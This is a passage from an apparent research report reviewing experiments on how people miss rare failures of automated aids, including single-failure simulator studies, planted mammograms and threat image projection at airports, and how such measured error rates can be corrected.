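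This distinction affects how an analyst should correct a laboratory rate. If a hospital replaces its screening software with a version that misses half as many cancers, a correction based only on target prevalence would predict no change in the conditional error rate, because cancers are as common as before. A correction based on the chance of finding a cancer in an unmarked image would predict a higher error rate, because that chance has fallen.

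Each target prevalence would also need a group without an aid, so that researchers could subtract the errors people make because targets are rare or hard to see. The scored failures should be the same images in every condition, because an aid that misses 2% of targets might otherwise miss harder ones than an aid that misses 50%. To keep practice from producing a difference like the one among the NASA pilots, researchers could vary the failure rate in a long first phase and then score everyone on an identical set of cases.

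None of the experiments described here crossed target prevalence with failure prevalence in this way. Parasuraman and colleagues came closest by changing the routine's reliability, but even their less frequent failures were common. The lowest failure prevalence in Kunar and colleagues' mammogram experiments was 0.8%. The bar-judging aid may have missed targets in only 0.5% of cases, but that experiment provides no separate error rate for those cases. The hypothetical screening aid described earlier misses a cancer in only 0.05% of cases, one-sixteenth of the lowest rate in the mammogram experiments.

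Researchers could test a failure rate of 0.05% by pooling results across volunteers. If 24 volunteers judged 5,000 images each, as in the second mammogram experiment, they would see about 60 failures in total. If the true error rate were 20%, the group estimate would have a standard error of about five percentage points, or somewhat more if volunteers differed widely. That is precise enough to distinguish 20% from the 2% that Kunar and colleagues measured when the aid failed on every fifth image.

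## Experiments with a single or first aid failure

Researchers can also make failures rare by exposing each participant to only one. In a single-failure experiment, participants first use an aid that makes no errors, for long enough to come to depend on it. The aid then fails once without warning, and the researcher records whether the participant catches the failure, which gives one yes-or-no result per person.

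In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk given at NASA, Wickens (2021) explains that the first failure should be measured separately because people don't expect it at all and so cope especially badly with it. The first-failure effect is worse performance on the first aid failure than on later ones. (*Learning From the Slips of Others* uses the same name for the lasting influence of a first failure on how people treat the system afterwards.) If performance is much worse on the first failure, an average over many failures in a session mostly describes people who already know that the aid can fail.

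### One failure in half an hour

In their 1993 experiments, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used an aid that missed at least 12% of malfunctions, so their failure rates could be criticized as artificially high. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) designed the experiment in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* to address this criticism. They divided 36 students into three groups of 12. One group tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored the engines simultaneously in a flight simulation. Another only monitored the engines in the same simulation, and the third did a simple visual vigilance task. The automation failed once in each 30-minute session, and a practice block beforehand was meant to lower the students' expectations of a failure.

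Students who did all three flight tasks detected 58% of the failures, though they had detected 83% of the engine malfunctions in manual practice. Students who only had to monitor detected 88% of the failures. The conditional error rate was therefore 42% for students with three tasks and 12% for those who only monitored, although the failure was equally rare for both groups.

People overlook aid failures even when only one occurs. The comparison with manual practice is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because practice came first and the students may have been more tired afterwards.

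Busy students were also more likely to catch a failure in the first ten minutes of a session than in the last ten. Growing dependence on the automation could explain the drop, but so could ordinary loss of alertness, since the group with the simple vigilance task declined in the same way. Students who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

The 42% error rate is lower than the 67% that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found with far more frequent failures. But the experiments used different participants and schedules, and a rate based on 12 students is imprecise, so we can't conclude that rarer failures made people more careful.

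### Longer experience, drivers and controllers

Half an hour is a short time in which to learn to depend on an aid, and *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) allowed longer. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring its displays for failures. The second study tested whether they could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored poorly when the system was realistically reliable, and with highly reliable systems they got worse as they gained experience. More demanding displays made the decline steeper. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) appears to be the journal version of the same work.

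If performance keeps declining over several sessions, an error rate measured in a single session understates the errors of people who have used an aid for months. Bailey also found that participants who trusted the system more monitored it less well, though overlooking failures may have kept their trust high.

Drivers have shown a similar weakness. In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) had 20 people drive a simulated car that controlled its own speed. When the system failed, the driver had to take over to avoid coming within 10 centimetres of the vehicle in front. Only half took over. The 50% is not a good estimate for someone who has to approve each output of a decision aid, because this automation acts on its own and gives the driver less to do.

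*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) found the problem in experienced air traffic controllers too. They used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft, and it helped them while it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they detected one conflict better without the aid than with it. Both conditions included the same conflict, so the difficulty of seeing it doesn't explain the result.

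The FAA's *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), however, compared monitoring with and without computer aiding and found no reliable evidence of complacency. Monitoring was the participants' only task, as it was for the students who caught 88% of failures, and people with no competing work have little to gain by neglecting the display.

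### Silence, wrong advice and no advice

Single-failure experiments can also compare different kinds of failure without one making participants wary of the other. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants completed several trials with an aid that correctly diagnosed faults in a simulated process. The aid then gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly made people slower.

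*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite ranking. For 40 minutes, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds that made two mistakes, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm, so the conditional error rates were 66% and 33%, respectively.

The two results are compatible because "missing" meant something different in each. A person who has to diagnose a fault and receives no diagnosis knows there is work to do, but a person watching a search feed gets no sign that anything is wrong when the aid misses a target. For risk analysis, an aid that visibly stops working is therefore a different case from one that wrongly gives no alert, even if an engineer would log both as missing output.

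Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, found a similar contrast in simulated air traffic control. Each of the 192 participants experienced one automation failure. Some had automation that highlighted conflicts between aircraft for them to resolve, and others had automation that resolved the conflicts itself. The share of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed than when the automatic resolution failed. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the highlighting to know where to look.

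When only the automatic resolution failed, participants with both functions missed the failure 8 percentage points less often than those with automatic resolution alone. With about 48 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups can reach 20 points, so only the 42-point difference is reliable.

How much of the task the aid does also matters. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested several aids for military command decisions. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), people who got wrong advice in that experiment decided less accurately than people with no aid, and the loss was greatest when the aid recommended one best option. Wickens describes the same tendency with a simulated robotic arm. After hours of practice and six trials with correct guidance, participants had a seventh trial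 in which wrong coordinates led the arm into a table. Those who had an autopilot did worse than those who steered along a guidance line themselves. However, the proximity warning failed on the same trial, so participants lost two safeguards at once.

In another experiment that Wickens presents, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that proposed ways to avoid a collision. Its first wrong proposal sent an aircraft into the path of another. Many participants accepted it, but far fewer did when they had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which made the new conflict easy to see. The error rate on an aid's first failure therefore depends partly on how hard the aid is to check.

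### What one failure teaches

To measure how an aid failure affects later errors, researchers must expose participants to a second failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) did this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid raised an alarm, named the cause and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to view tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each shown for ten seconds. They also had two small secondary tasks.

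Bahner and colleagues analyzed data from 23 engineering students, all of whom had been told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how many faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

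| Conditional error rate | Warned only | Warned and met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Four in five students who had only been warned made an error at the first missed fault. After that one failure, they did almost as well as the group that had experienced failures in training. The groups were very small (the percentages are consistent with errors by eight of ten students and two of eleven), but the difference at the first missed fault was statistically significant.

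Training with misses did not make students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. At the final fault, 74% of the students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers from the two groups. By then, every student had seen the aid miss at least two faults. Students trained with misses clicked on more information while the aid was silent (19 clicks a minute, compared with 14), but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others.

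Bahner and colleagues summarise a companion experiment from the same laboratory in which trainees encountered wrong diagnoses instead. They checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable and keep trusting the other.

The screening aid described earlier raises a false alert about once in ten cases and misses a cancer about once in 2,000, so its users get constant practice with false alerts. If they learn as the Berlin students did, that practice won't prepare them for a missed cancer, and they may react to each of these silent failures almost as if it were their first. Participants in a trial with many planted silent failures would learn to expect them within minutes.

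### How long the lesson lasts

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested whether the effect of an early wrong diagnosis fades after a long run of correct ones. It used the same life-support simulation with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. Only two of the groups received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. All participants were expecting five half-hour blocks, so they could not anticipate when the session would end.

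| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

In total, 9 of 44 students (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the first they had seen, and 2 of 44 (5%) when it was the second. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 5% level. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the threshold.

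The effect on an average error rate could be large. If people followed 20% of first wrong diagnoses and 5% of all later ones, a session with ten wrong diagnoses would yield an average error rate of 6.5%. Applying that average to workers who almost never see the aid fail would underestimate their error rate by a factor of about three. Keeping the later rate at 5% is a simplification, since nobody in this experiment saw a third wrong diagnosis.

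After an early failure, it took about 20 correct diagnoses for the students' trust to return to its starting level. But they kept checking 97% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% in the group with no failure, and this difference did not shrink over the two hours. Trust ratings alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the failure no longer affected the students. It is unknown whether the effect on checking would have lasted a month. This matters in a workplace with one failure a year, because it determines which of the two error rates applies.

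A longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly increase errors. Among students with no earlier failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made fewer errors than those who had seen five. But the 95% interval for the effect of the extra 15 diagnoses runs from 37 percentage points fewer errors to 10 points more, so the data don't rule out a decline like the one Bailey found.

### Looking without seeing

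The figures of 92% and 97% do not explain why people who checked so much still followed the wrong diagnosis. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students, more than two in five of those with an aid, accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Only seven of them had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the mistake had spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it had spent no more time than when the aid was right.

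In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not checked everything. Four of the other five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

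These students verified at a high rate, but their checks had become perfunctory and less likely to catch an error. A log of clicks would have recorded most of the errors in the first experiment as properly verified decisions. Extrapolating from verification logs alone is therefore likely to underestimate errors, particularly where people have opened the same screens hundreds of times and found nothing wrong.

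### When later failures are no easier

Some results conflict with the first-failure effect. The students who had seen the aid miss faults in training made as many errors at the second missed fault as at the first. This would be expected if they had already learned from those misses, but it also means that further failures may bring no further improvement. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment with tissue samples, uninformed participants did worse on the second five wrong recommendations than on the first five.

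Unnoticed failures probably explain this. Sibley and colleagues found that trust in the automation fell among participants who detected its failures and rose among those who did not. In the life-support simulation, an overlooked fault drove oxygen or pressure out of range, so a student who did not notice it in time would probably still find out later, whereas a wrongly classified tissue sample had no consequences that a participant could see.

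The first failure that matters is therefore the first one a person finds out about. A radiologist who never learns of several cancers that she and the software both missed can be in the same position as someone who has encountered no failures. Training by exposure to failures should likewise help only if trainees find out about them. Bahner and colleagues gave feedback after every training unit, and a hospital that planted misses without revealing them afterwards could not expect the same benefit.

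The first-failure rate also varies widely. Using versions of one simulation, a single laboratory found that 20%, more than 40% and 74% of students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. The versions differed in training, the aid's functions and the secondary tasks, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Measuring the response to a first failure removes a source of bias, but analysts still can't assume that the rate will hold for another task.

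### The number of people required

With one observation per person, a precise estimate requires many participants. If seven of 12 people catch a failure, the detection rate is 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 81% by Wilson's method for small samples. The corresponding interval for the conditional error rate is 19% to 68%. For de Waard and colleagues' drivers, where the count was 10 of 20, the interval is 30% to 70%.

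The students in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment probably contributed two sessions each, because 88% of 12 people is not a whole number (10 of 12 is 83% and 11 of 12 is 92%). Treating the sessions as 24 independent observations narrows the interval around 58% to 39–76%. But the failure in a student's second session was no longer the first, so the narrower interval is partly based on responses to later failures.

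The number of people needed for a given margin of error follows from the standard formula

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

where p is the expected rate and h is half the width of the 95% interval. With p at 58%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Margin of error (h) | People needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 |
| 10 points | 94 |
| 5 points | 374 |
| 3 points | 1,038 |

A margin of 5 points therefore requires about 374 people, or 385 if the researcher doesn't know the likely rate and assumes the worst case of 50%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. To estimate the difference between two groups to within 5 points, such as groups with and without an earlier failure, a researcher would need about 750 people in each. Even Bowden and colleagues' sample of 192 is far too small for that.

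Showing each person several failures reduces the number of participants needed, but ten failures per person don't provide ten times as much information, because some people are consistently careful and others aren't. The effective number of observations shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of failures per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's responses. With ten failures and an invented but plausible correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and a margin of error of 5 points requires about 138 people. Nine of each person's ten failures also occur after that person has already seen the aid fail. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, which examines how drivers react when an automated car stops steering without warning, describes the same dilemma. Reliable estimates need repeated failures, but these can give people practice at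 handling events that are supposed to surprise them.

A compromise is to give every participant several failures and report the first one separately. The first-failure error rate then has a wide confidence interval because the sample is small, but the later failures show how quickly people adapt. Most experiments with many failures already collect these data, so researchers could publish them without testing anyone new.

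### Half an hour and two weeks

One failure in 30 minutes is still frequent compared with real monitoring work. Craig, who studied vigilance at work, estimated that in some monitoring jobs a critical signal arises about once in two weeks. Two 40-hour weeks contain 160 half-hours, so failures in a single-failure session are 160 times as frequent as Craig's signals. Failures of an aid that detects those signals would be even rarer. If the aid caught 90% of them, its user would meet a silent failure about once in 20 weeks.

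This frequency can't influence a participant who has not yet met the failure and doesn't know that there will be one. What the short session does limit is how much evidence the person can gather that the aid is dependable. Someone who has seen n correct outputs and no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five correct diagnoses, a person can rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. After 20, the most that Manzey and colleagues' students saw in the test session before the final failure, the limit is 14%. Even the students who saw 20 therefore had no good reason to think that their aid failed less often than Skitka's, which was wrong on 6% of events of each type. A worker who has seen 2,000 correct outputs can rule out failure rates above 0.15%.

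Students in a laboratory also have reasons to be suspicious apart from the aid's record. They know they are in an experiment, the researchers have often told them that the aid can fail, and they only have to stay alert for an hour or two. All of this suggests that first-failure rates from short sessions underestimate the error rate of workers who do the same task with a dependable aid. However, workers may also have more skill and more to lose, which would lower their error rate, and no single-failure experiment with students can determine which influence is stronger.

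A realistic experiment would be very expensive. To measure users' error rate at an aid's first failure to within 5 percentage points, after two weeks of correct outputs, a researcher would have to employ 374 people for 80 hours each. Each person would provide only one answer, so 374 answers would take almost 30,000 hours of work.

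## Evidence from working screeners and known cases slipped into real work

Paying volunteers to use an aid for two weeks is expensive, but radiologists and airport screeners already look for rare targets as part of their jobs. Researchers can slip cases with known answers into their normal workload and count the errors to see whether laboratory error rates hold in real work, provided the planted cases don't change how the screeners and radiologists behave.

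### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, planted cases at the breast-screening service of an urban US hospital. They chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and record numbers, and added them to the normal workflow over nine months. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part, and each planted case went to only one of them. None reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

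| | Clinic (about 1% of cases have cancer) | Laboratory (50% have cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on normal cases | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, at least one of the six readers found each of these cancers, and all six found seven of them. Because only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, the 30% miss rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 44%. Wolfe points out that it matches other estimates of how many cancers screening misses (20% to 30%), and suggests that perhaps half of those misses are due to the rarity of cancer.

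The average rates imply that the criterion (c) was 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory, and that sensitivity (d') was lower, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. The higher criterion alone would have raised the miss rate from 12% to about 23%, and the lower d' accounts for the rest of the increase. Sensitivity may have been lower because radiologists stopped searching sooner in the clinic, but pooling 14 readers with different criteria would also lower the measured d'.

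An ideal observer would have raised the criterion by about 2.9. The radiologists made only about 15% of that shift, compared with 57% for the drivers who received feedback on every answer. The 15% figure may understate the radiologists' response to rarity. Missing a real patient's cancer is worse than missing one in a test, so concern for patients would have lowered the criterion in the clinic and hidden part of the effect.

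The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require something that makes radiologists miss more cancers when they believe they are doing their real job, whereas motivation should make them miss fewer. But interruptions and time pressure could also increase misses. A cleaner comparison is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

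The planted cases raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which Evans and colleagues considered too small a change to matter. These figures imply roughly 7,000 real cases with about 20 cancers, so the planted cancers outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one. But the radiologists had little chance to notice this, because they learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, which happened at most about three times per radiologist on average.

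Detection software had also marked the mammograms. The published rates combine the cancers that the software marked with those it missed, so they are not conditional error rates. They show that a laboratory session can understate a professional's miss rate by a factor of 2.5, but not how much the software contributed.

### Mixed results from other professionals

An earlier study, *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), describes nine experienced radiologists who reread mammograms they had previously read in practice, mixed with others new to them. The test set had more cancers than normal practice. The radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another there. The researchers judged performance on both sensitivity and specificity, so better overall performance in the clinic doesn't rule out a higher miss rate there. Still, the result is a reason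 not to assume that every laboratory test makes professionals look better than they are.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, reanalysed an experiment in which prevalence had not affected how well radiologists told abnormal cases from normal ones. According to Evans and colleagues, the radiologists' confidence ratings did shift with prevalence, which is consistent with a change in their criterion for calling a case abnormal.

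In 2013, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that rarity lowered d' in this study and in a study of cytologists who screened for cervical cancer. In both studies, a burst of frequent targets temporarily lowered the criterion and raised d'. Chen and Howe add that the effect of such bursts wears off within a few dozen cases.

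Job experience doesn't seem to protect people either. *When experience does not promote expertise* compared bar and access security staff with people outside the profession on a task of matching faces to identity documents. Participants were worse at telling mismatches from matches when mismatches were rare, and the professionals did no better overall than the others.

These findings complicate any correction that moves only the criterion, because such a correction assumes that d' stays constant. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in d' on average, but d' fell in several of the studies with professionals. If d' also falls when an aid's failures become rare, the corrected error rate will still be too low.

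Beliefs about prevalence can change how radiologists read the same images. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* uses data from two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists who read 30 chest X-rays. Fifteen X-rays were abnormal in every condition, but the researchers told the readers to expect 9, 15 or 22. Readers spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected the fewest abnormalities, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found longer scrutiny when readers expected more abnormalities, but no difference in accuracy. Even the lowest expected rate, 30%, was high, so the extra time may have been unnecessary at those rates.

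### Fictitious threats in real luggage

Airports routinely use threat image projection, which merges stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs with the X-ray images of real passengers' bags and then notifies the screener that the threat was fictitious. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the system is meant to show screeners threats more often and to give them feedback that they almost never get from real threats. Airports also use it to measure performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

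At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. The 12% they missed is not a good estimate of how often they would miss a real threat, partly because some projections look fake. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags.

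Screeners who recognise the projected threat images as artificial may start looking for flaws in the picture instead of for weapons, which would raise their scores without improving safety. The images that looked artificial also tended to be easier, with less clutter and fewer objects covering the threat. An airport could therefore get a more realistic hit rate by excluding the images that screeners judge to be artificial.

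The United States also runs covert tests, in which role players try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit of the Transportation Security Administration, found problems with both measures. Airports had not reported complete projection data in any year from 2009 to 2014, and the agency had concluded that pass rates from one covert testing programme probably overstated screeners' performance. The audit doesn't publish the scores. Peltier and Becker cite miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, which is hard to reconcile with an 88% hit rate on projected threats. But a person smuggling an item can hide it more carefully than software does, so the gap can't be attributed to projection alone.

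Projection may also change the performance it measures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Such an effect would help screeners catch more weapons, but it would also bias estimates of how many they would miss without the projections.

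### Planted targets mainly help people find similar ones

Becker and colleagues measured this influence in four laboratory experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each student did one session of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another session that added 50 displays with feedback. For 50 of the students, the added displays all contained a T and appeared at random among the others. These "probe trials" raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. The other students saw the added displays in one block halfway through the session, and half of those displays contained a T.

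Both methods significantly improved detection in the original 250 displays, which never gave feedback. False alarms stayed below about 2%. Students also took longer to answer "absent" (2.99 seconds on average, compared with 2.76), which suggests they searched more thoroughly.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all of the planted targets were of one kind, students became better at finding that kind but not the other. The fourth experiment planted one target in 80% of the probe trials and the other in 20%, with these results in the real trials:

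| Real targets missed | No planted targets | Planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Target in 80% of probe trials | 29.5% | 21.1% |
| Target in 20% of probe trials | 33.1% | 30.1% |

Only the improvement in the first row was significant. A researcher who used such a session to estimate the normal miss rate for the first target would have gotten 21% instead of almost 30%.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why the benefit didn't spread to other targets. With planted targets, students looked more often, early in each search, at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted most. They were also more likely to look at the target when there was one. When there was no target, they looked at about as many shapes as before.

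Half of the students in the fourth experiment received no feedback on the probe trials, but planted targets still helped them find the more common kind of target. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by raising perceived prevalence. But they recommend feedback because people can't count planted targets they overlook, and students without feedback missed about 30% of them.

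In Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. To improve breast cancer screening, Chen and Howe proposed having one radiologist read each mammogram and using the time saved for "catch trials", which are extra images that always contain a target. They tested the idea on volunteers who looked for faint letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in another. The catch trials raised target prevalence from 4% to 44%, which requires about 70 planted images for every 100 real ones. The volunteers knew about the catch trials, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

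Catch trials probably led to more hits than double reading in both experiments, but also to more false alarms. With the tumour-like discs, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d' was roughly the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

The two sets of results are consistent. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so Becker and colleagues' students could search harder without making more false alarms. Blurred discs on a noisy background are ambiguous, and people who expect more of them will report more harmless spots. Chen and Howe also compared catch trials only with a second reader, so catch trials may still be better than leaving a single reader without help. Checking an AI's advice could resemble either task, because a wrong date is obvious to anyone who looks it up, while a doubtful diagnosis may stay doubtful after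 an hour's reading.

### A field experiment with paid labellers

AI developers pay people to label images, and many check the labels by mixing in images with known answers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) varied these known images on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type, without AI advice.

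One image in three had a known answer. Participants received feedback only on these images, which also determined who won prizes. Blasts appeared in 20% of the other images and, depending on the participant, in either 20% or 50% of the known images. Participants in the 50% group missed fewer blasts in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms. The known images were supposed to check the quality of participants' labels, but raising the share of blasts among them changed those labels, even though the overall share rose only from 20% to 30%.

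Epping and colleagues also tested whether a calculation could repair the labels afterwards. Some participants gave a probability, p, instead of a yes or no, and the researchers converted it to a new probability, f(p), with the formula

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The number α stretches or compresses the answers, and β shifts them all towards yes or no. The researchers estimated both from the known images. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.69, an answer of 36% becomes 75%.

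When 20% of the known images were blasts, correcting each person separately raised individual miss rates from 35–40% to about 60%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. One likely reason is that when blasts are rare, an accurate probability for an ambiguous cell is often below 50%, so a 50% cut-off labels the cell as harmless.

The researchers then averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image and applied the formula again to the averages, which were much too low. About three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. After the second correction, the group missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of other cells. Groups of nine who answered yes or no had missed 28% of blasts.

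Averaging without a correction can increase misses. Epping and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which students missed 51% of blasts at 10% prevalence, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A hospital can't assume a second or third checker will catch an aid's rare mistakes if all of them have learned to expect none.

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases. One has the same prevalence as the real work and is used only to measure errors. The other is used to give workers feedback and has whatever prevalence produces the best balance of errors. Threat image projection uses the same images to measure errors and give feedback.

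### Planting wrong AI advice

These programmes all plant targets, but none plants wrong AI advice in live work, so anyone designing one that does has to extrapolate from them. The closest deployed system is threat image projection. *Can radiologists learn from airport baggage screening* states that radiology has no workflow strategy of its own against the prevalence effect.

Planting more failures makes the measured error rate more precise but the working conditions less realistic. Suppose a radiology department reads 20,000 unmarked cases a year, and ten of them contain a cancer that the software missed. To measure an error rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points, the department needs about 80 planted failures. Planting them all in one year would make silent failures nine times as common.

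If readers came to expect the higher rate, the measured miss rate would be distorted. Under the theoretical model, a reader with a d' of 2 who makes half of the optimal shift would miss 82% of silent failures at the natural rate and 64% at the raised rate. Planting 20 failures a year for four years would reduce the distortion, giving a measured miss rate of 73%, but the hospital might have replaced the software by then. Several hospitals with the same software could instead share the planting and finish within a year.

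The planted errors should be mistakes the aid has actually made, with its usual wording and confidence scores, because invented ones may stand out, as a third of the projected threats did. The mix of errors also matters. If most are wrong drug doses, staff may start checking doses more carefully but remain just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The measured rate would then understate how often staff accept wrong doses in ordinary work, and it would not show how often they accept wrong diagnoses.

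A hospital that plants errors to train its staff should reveal each one immediately, especially those the staff missed, because students who had learned of an aid's misses in training caught far more of its later ones. If the hospital wants to measure errors instead, it should wait until the study ends, except when a radiologist finds a planted cancer and tries to recall a patient who doesn't exist. Evans and colleagues revealed a planted case only at that point.

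Staff should know that the programme exists, even if they don't know which cases are planted. The radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent, and an ethics board approved it. Announcing the programme may make staff more careful for a while, so researchers could discard the first few weeks of data. Using the scores to discipline individuals would give staff a reason to hunt for planted cases. Those scores would also mostly reflect chance, because each person would see only a handful of planted errors.

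The most important safety rule is never to attach false advice to a real patient's case, because someone who misses the error may act on it. A hospital can instead take an old case with a known outcome that the aid got wrong, and enter it under a fictitious name. It must then block every prescription, appointment and report that could follow from the record. Planted errors can still harm real patients indirectly if they make staff overrule correct advice more often. In screening, each additional percentage point of false alarms means recalling about 100 more healthy people per 10,000 screened, so the hospital should monitor its recall rate and stop if it climbs.

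Researchers cannot slip fictitious cases into some kinds of work. A surgeon in the middle of an operation or an air traffic controller directing aircraft has only real cases, and a planted error could kill someone before anybody revealed it. Researchers have to test aids for this work in simulators, where people know that nobody will die.

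## Correcting a measured error rate for rare failures

People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so their error rates may not apply to ordinary work. Nuclear engineers have struggled with this problem for decades because real accidents are too rare to provide much data on how control-room crews respond.

### Crews who expect an emergency

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a series of experiments for the NRC in which licensed operators handled emergencies in training simulators. The operators didn't know which events were coming, but they were there for training. In *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, Krois and Haas (1985) think it reasonable to suppose that the operators expected emergencies and so noticed symptoms sooner.

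The researchers compared simulator results with plant records, using the time operators took to make their first correct manual action. *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, a report from the programme, describes this comparison as a calibration that would let analysts extrapolate simulator results to the field with more confidence.

Experienced operators of boiling-water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the field records. Relatively inexperienced operators of pressurized-water reactors were at least as slow in the simulator as in the field. A later comparison, using records from the plant that the simulator reproduced, found that this group's simulator and field times were closer. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive but not conclusive. Usable records were scarce, and staff who kept logs by hand typically rounded times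 to the nearest minute.

An analyst can't use the factor of six or seven to correct an error rate, because the calibration compared only response times, and the crews' error rates in the simulator had no apparent relationship with those times. Crews made omission errors about 5% of the time, but these were skipped steps in the procedures, not missed problems that an aid had failed to flag.

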